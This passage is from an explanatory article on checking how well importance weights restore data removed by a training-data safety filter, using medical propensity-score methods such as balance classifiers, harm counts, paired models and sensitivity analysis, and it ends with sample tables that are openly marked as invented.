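The weights based on beaches are the best of the three because they restore both features, but the strongest second classifier gives them the worst score. It detects the 900 removed images, which no weights can bring back. It also detects that the surviving beach images make up 15% of the weighted data, while the same images make up only 6% of the target.

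A strong enough classifier will therefore always find what the filter removed. In this example, a lab that used one to choose its weights would end up using none. The second classifier should detect the features that the lab wants to restore and little else, and the lab should say which classifier it used. The lab can also publish results for a stronger classifier and have people look at the target items that the stronger classifier identifies most confidently. If most are harmful images that the filter was meant to remove, a score above 0.5 is no cause for concern. If many are harmless photos of one kind, the lab has found a gap in the reweighted data. Running the same test on two random halves of the target shows how much the score varies by chance.

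### Features the classifier never used

OpenAI's keyword count is the best published example of a check on held-out features. The count took only a few minutes on the company's computing cluster, so a lab could count every common word and publish the ones whose frequency changed most. Readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the lab had picked words that made the weights look good.

For web text, the held-out features could be each document's website, language and year. For training episodes, they could be each prompt's source and difficulty. For images, captions often leave out details such as a person's gender, so the lab also needs people or an automatic tagger to label a sample.

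### Counting missed harm

Weights can amplify harmful items that the filter missed. In the knife example, 30 missed photos came to count as 130. To measure this effect, a lab can draw two samples of the items that passed the filter, one uniformly at random and one with each item's chance of selection proportional to its weight, and have reviewers label both. The harmful shares of the two samples estimate the shares before and after weighting. The weights in the knife example raised the harmful share from 0.3% to 1.3%, so samples of 2,000 each would contain about 7 and 26 harmful items.

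Medicine has no established threshold for this check, so a lab should decide before labelling how large an increase in the share of harmful items it will accept. Finding no harmful items in a sample of 2,000 is still compatible with a true share of about 0.15%, which would be 300,000 images in a dataset of 200 million.

### Paired small models

All these checks concern the data, but the trained model's behavior is what ultimately matters. OpenAI trained one GLIDE model on unfiltered data and another on filtered data. A third model, trained from scratch on the filtered data with weights, would complete the comparison. Wu and colleagues similarly trained their model of treatment outcomes with and without weights, and the weighted version did better on every measure of error they reported for this test.

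For any feature of the output, the lab can calculate how much of the filter's effect the weights undid:

share recovered = (reweighted – filtered) / (unfiltered – filtered)

Suppose the unfiltered model draws a woman in 20% of its images for "a ceo", the filtered model in 5% and the reweighted model in 14%. Reweighting has reversed 60% of the shift. With 400 images from each model, this figure has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the lab needs many prompts, and preferably several training runs with different random starting points. It should also report how often each model produces unsafe images, because weights that restore the mix could also restore some of the harm.

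Reweighting may affect small models differently from large ones, especially if the small models are trained for fewer passes through the data. The lab also has to keep the unfiltered model internal, and must still remove illegal material from its data before training it.

### Sensitivity to unmeasured features

An unmeasured feature can overturn a result that passes every balance check. A 1990 review concluded that the available data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who didn't. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) uses this example to introduce a method for working out how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to overturn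 a result.

They start with the estimated keep probability e(x) and let the true probability depend on something else as well, which they call y. A number Λ (lambda) limits how much difference y can make:

1/Λ ≤ (odds of survival given x and y) / (odds of survival given x) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, y makes no difference. If it is 2, y can at most double or halve the odds. As before, the weight 1/e is the sum of 1, for the item itself, and (1 – e)/e, for the removed items it represents. Only the second part is in doubt, so Zhao and colleagues multiply it by an unknown number z between 1/Λ and Λ:

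weight = 1 + z · (1 – e)/e

A computer then finds the values of z that maximize or minimize the weighted average. This is quick because the largest average always comes from setting z = Λ for every item whose outcome is above some cut-off and z = 1/Λ for the rest.

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues compared blood mercury in 234 people who ate a lot of fish with that in 873 people who ate little or none. With Λ = 1, the difference was 1.86 on a scale where each unit means a doubling, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.63 to 2.06. With Λ = 2.72, the interval widened to between 0.61 and 2.99, and it included zero only at the next value of Λ they tried, 7.39. An unmeasured feature would therefore have to change the odds of eating a lot of fish by a factor of more than 2.72 to explain away the result. They concluded that eating fish raises mercury levels, and considered this fairly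 strong evidence that the conclusion is somewhat insensitive to unmeasured features.

To apply this to a filter, suppose a lab wants to know what share of its 1,500 original beach photos showed someone over 60, but has recorded age only for the 600 photos the filter kept. Sixty of these show an older person, so the ordinary weights give an estimate of 10%. The keep probability is 0.4, so each kept photo represents 1.5 removed photos. With Λ = 2, a photo of an older person could count for as much as 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, and any other photo for as little as 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which gives 20%. Swapping these two weights gives 5%. Requiring the weights to add up to the original 1,500 photos narrows the range to 7–16%.

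The data can't determine Λ, but the strongest feature the lab has measured is a reasonable guide. If that feature triples the odds of survival, the lab could report results for values of Λ up to 3. For the filter's own score, no finite value is large enough, because the score alone decides which items survive. The method therefore suits broad features such as age. It is also less reliable when some keep probabilities are close to zero. In simulations of 200 people with this problem, the 90% intervals missed the true value 14% to 34% of the time instead of 10%.

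A lab can also label a sample of the photos it removed, if it still has them. Medical researchers can't do the equivalent, because they can't observe how an untreated patient would have responded to the treatment. Sensitivity analysis is most useful when the lab has deleted the removed data or doesn't want anyone to look at it.

### How often researchers report these checks

Medical researchers have often left these checks out. Granger and colleagues reviewed 894 papers published in high-ranking medical journals between 2014 and 2016, and found that 20.9% didn't say whether anyone had assessed the propensity score. Among papers that used weighting, the figure was 26%. Austin and Stuart examined 29 papers from 2014 that used weighting. Fourteen checked balance after weighting, three described the weights, and only two did both. Two of the fourteen said they had compared the groups but gave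 no results. Sensitivity analysis was rarer still. *Propensity score matching in otolaryngologic literature*, a review of 92 studies in ear, nose and throat medicine, found it in four.

Practice improved as statisticians published more guidance. Judging by the reviews that Granger and colleagues compared, the share of medical papers using standardized differences rose from 4% in 1996–2003 to 42% in 2016. A standard form might help AI labs in the same way, because readers would notice an empty row more easily than a diagnostic left out of the prose.

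### A sample record

The two tables below describe an imaginary dataset, and every figure in them is invented. The first covers the dataset as a whole.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 million captioned images |
| Filter | Sexual content; removed 8 million images (4%) |
| Labels on removed images | 940 of 1,000 were harmless |
| Target distribution | Unfiltered data |
| Source classifier | Logistic regression on an image embedding of 512 numbers, with ten-fold cross-fitting |
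| Estimated keep probabilities | Lowest 0.016; above 1 for 0.3% of surviving images |
| Weights before capping | Mean 0.99, median 0.97, 99th percentile 2.1, largest 61 |
| Cap | 20, fixed before training; affects 0.02% of surviving images and discards 0.1% of the target |
| Effective sample size | 171 million, from 192 million surviving images |
| Second classifier, same embedding | c statistic 0.512 without weights, 0.503 with weights |
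| Second classifier, fine-tuned image network | c statistic 0.519 without weights, 0.527 with weights |
| Harmful images that the filter missed | 4 of 2,000 drawn at random; 10 of 2,000 drawn by weight |
| Sensitivity analysis | People over 60 in swimwear photos: 8%, or 6% to 12% with Λ = 2 |
| Paired small models, 50 prompts | Median share recovered 55%; unsafe outputs 3.1% (unfiltered), 0.6% (filtered), 0.7% (reweighted) |

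The second table covers three features, though a real record would list many more. Breastfeeding photos easily meet the medical limit of 0.1, but even after weighting they have only 4% of their original share, so the lab should list them as a gap that the weights did not close.

| Feature (all figures invented) | Share of target | Ratio to target, before and after weighting | Standardized difference, before and after | Surviving images | Effective sample size |
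|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" in the caption (held out) | 9.0% | 0.88, 0.98 | –0.04, –0.01 | 15.2 million | 13.1 million |
| Swimwear | 1.0% | 0.55, 0.97 | –0.05, 0.00 | 1.06 million | 0.8 million |
| Breastfeeding | 0.01% | 0.002, 0.04 | –0.01, –0.01 | 40 | 40 |
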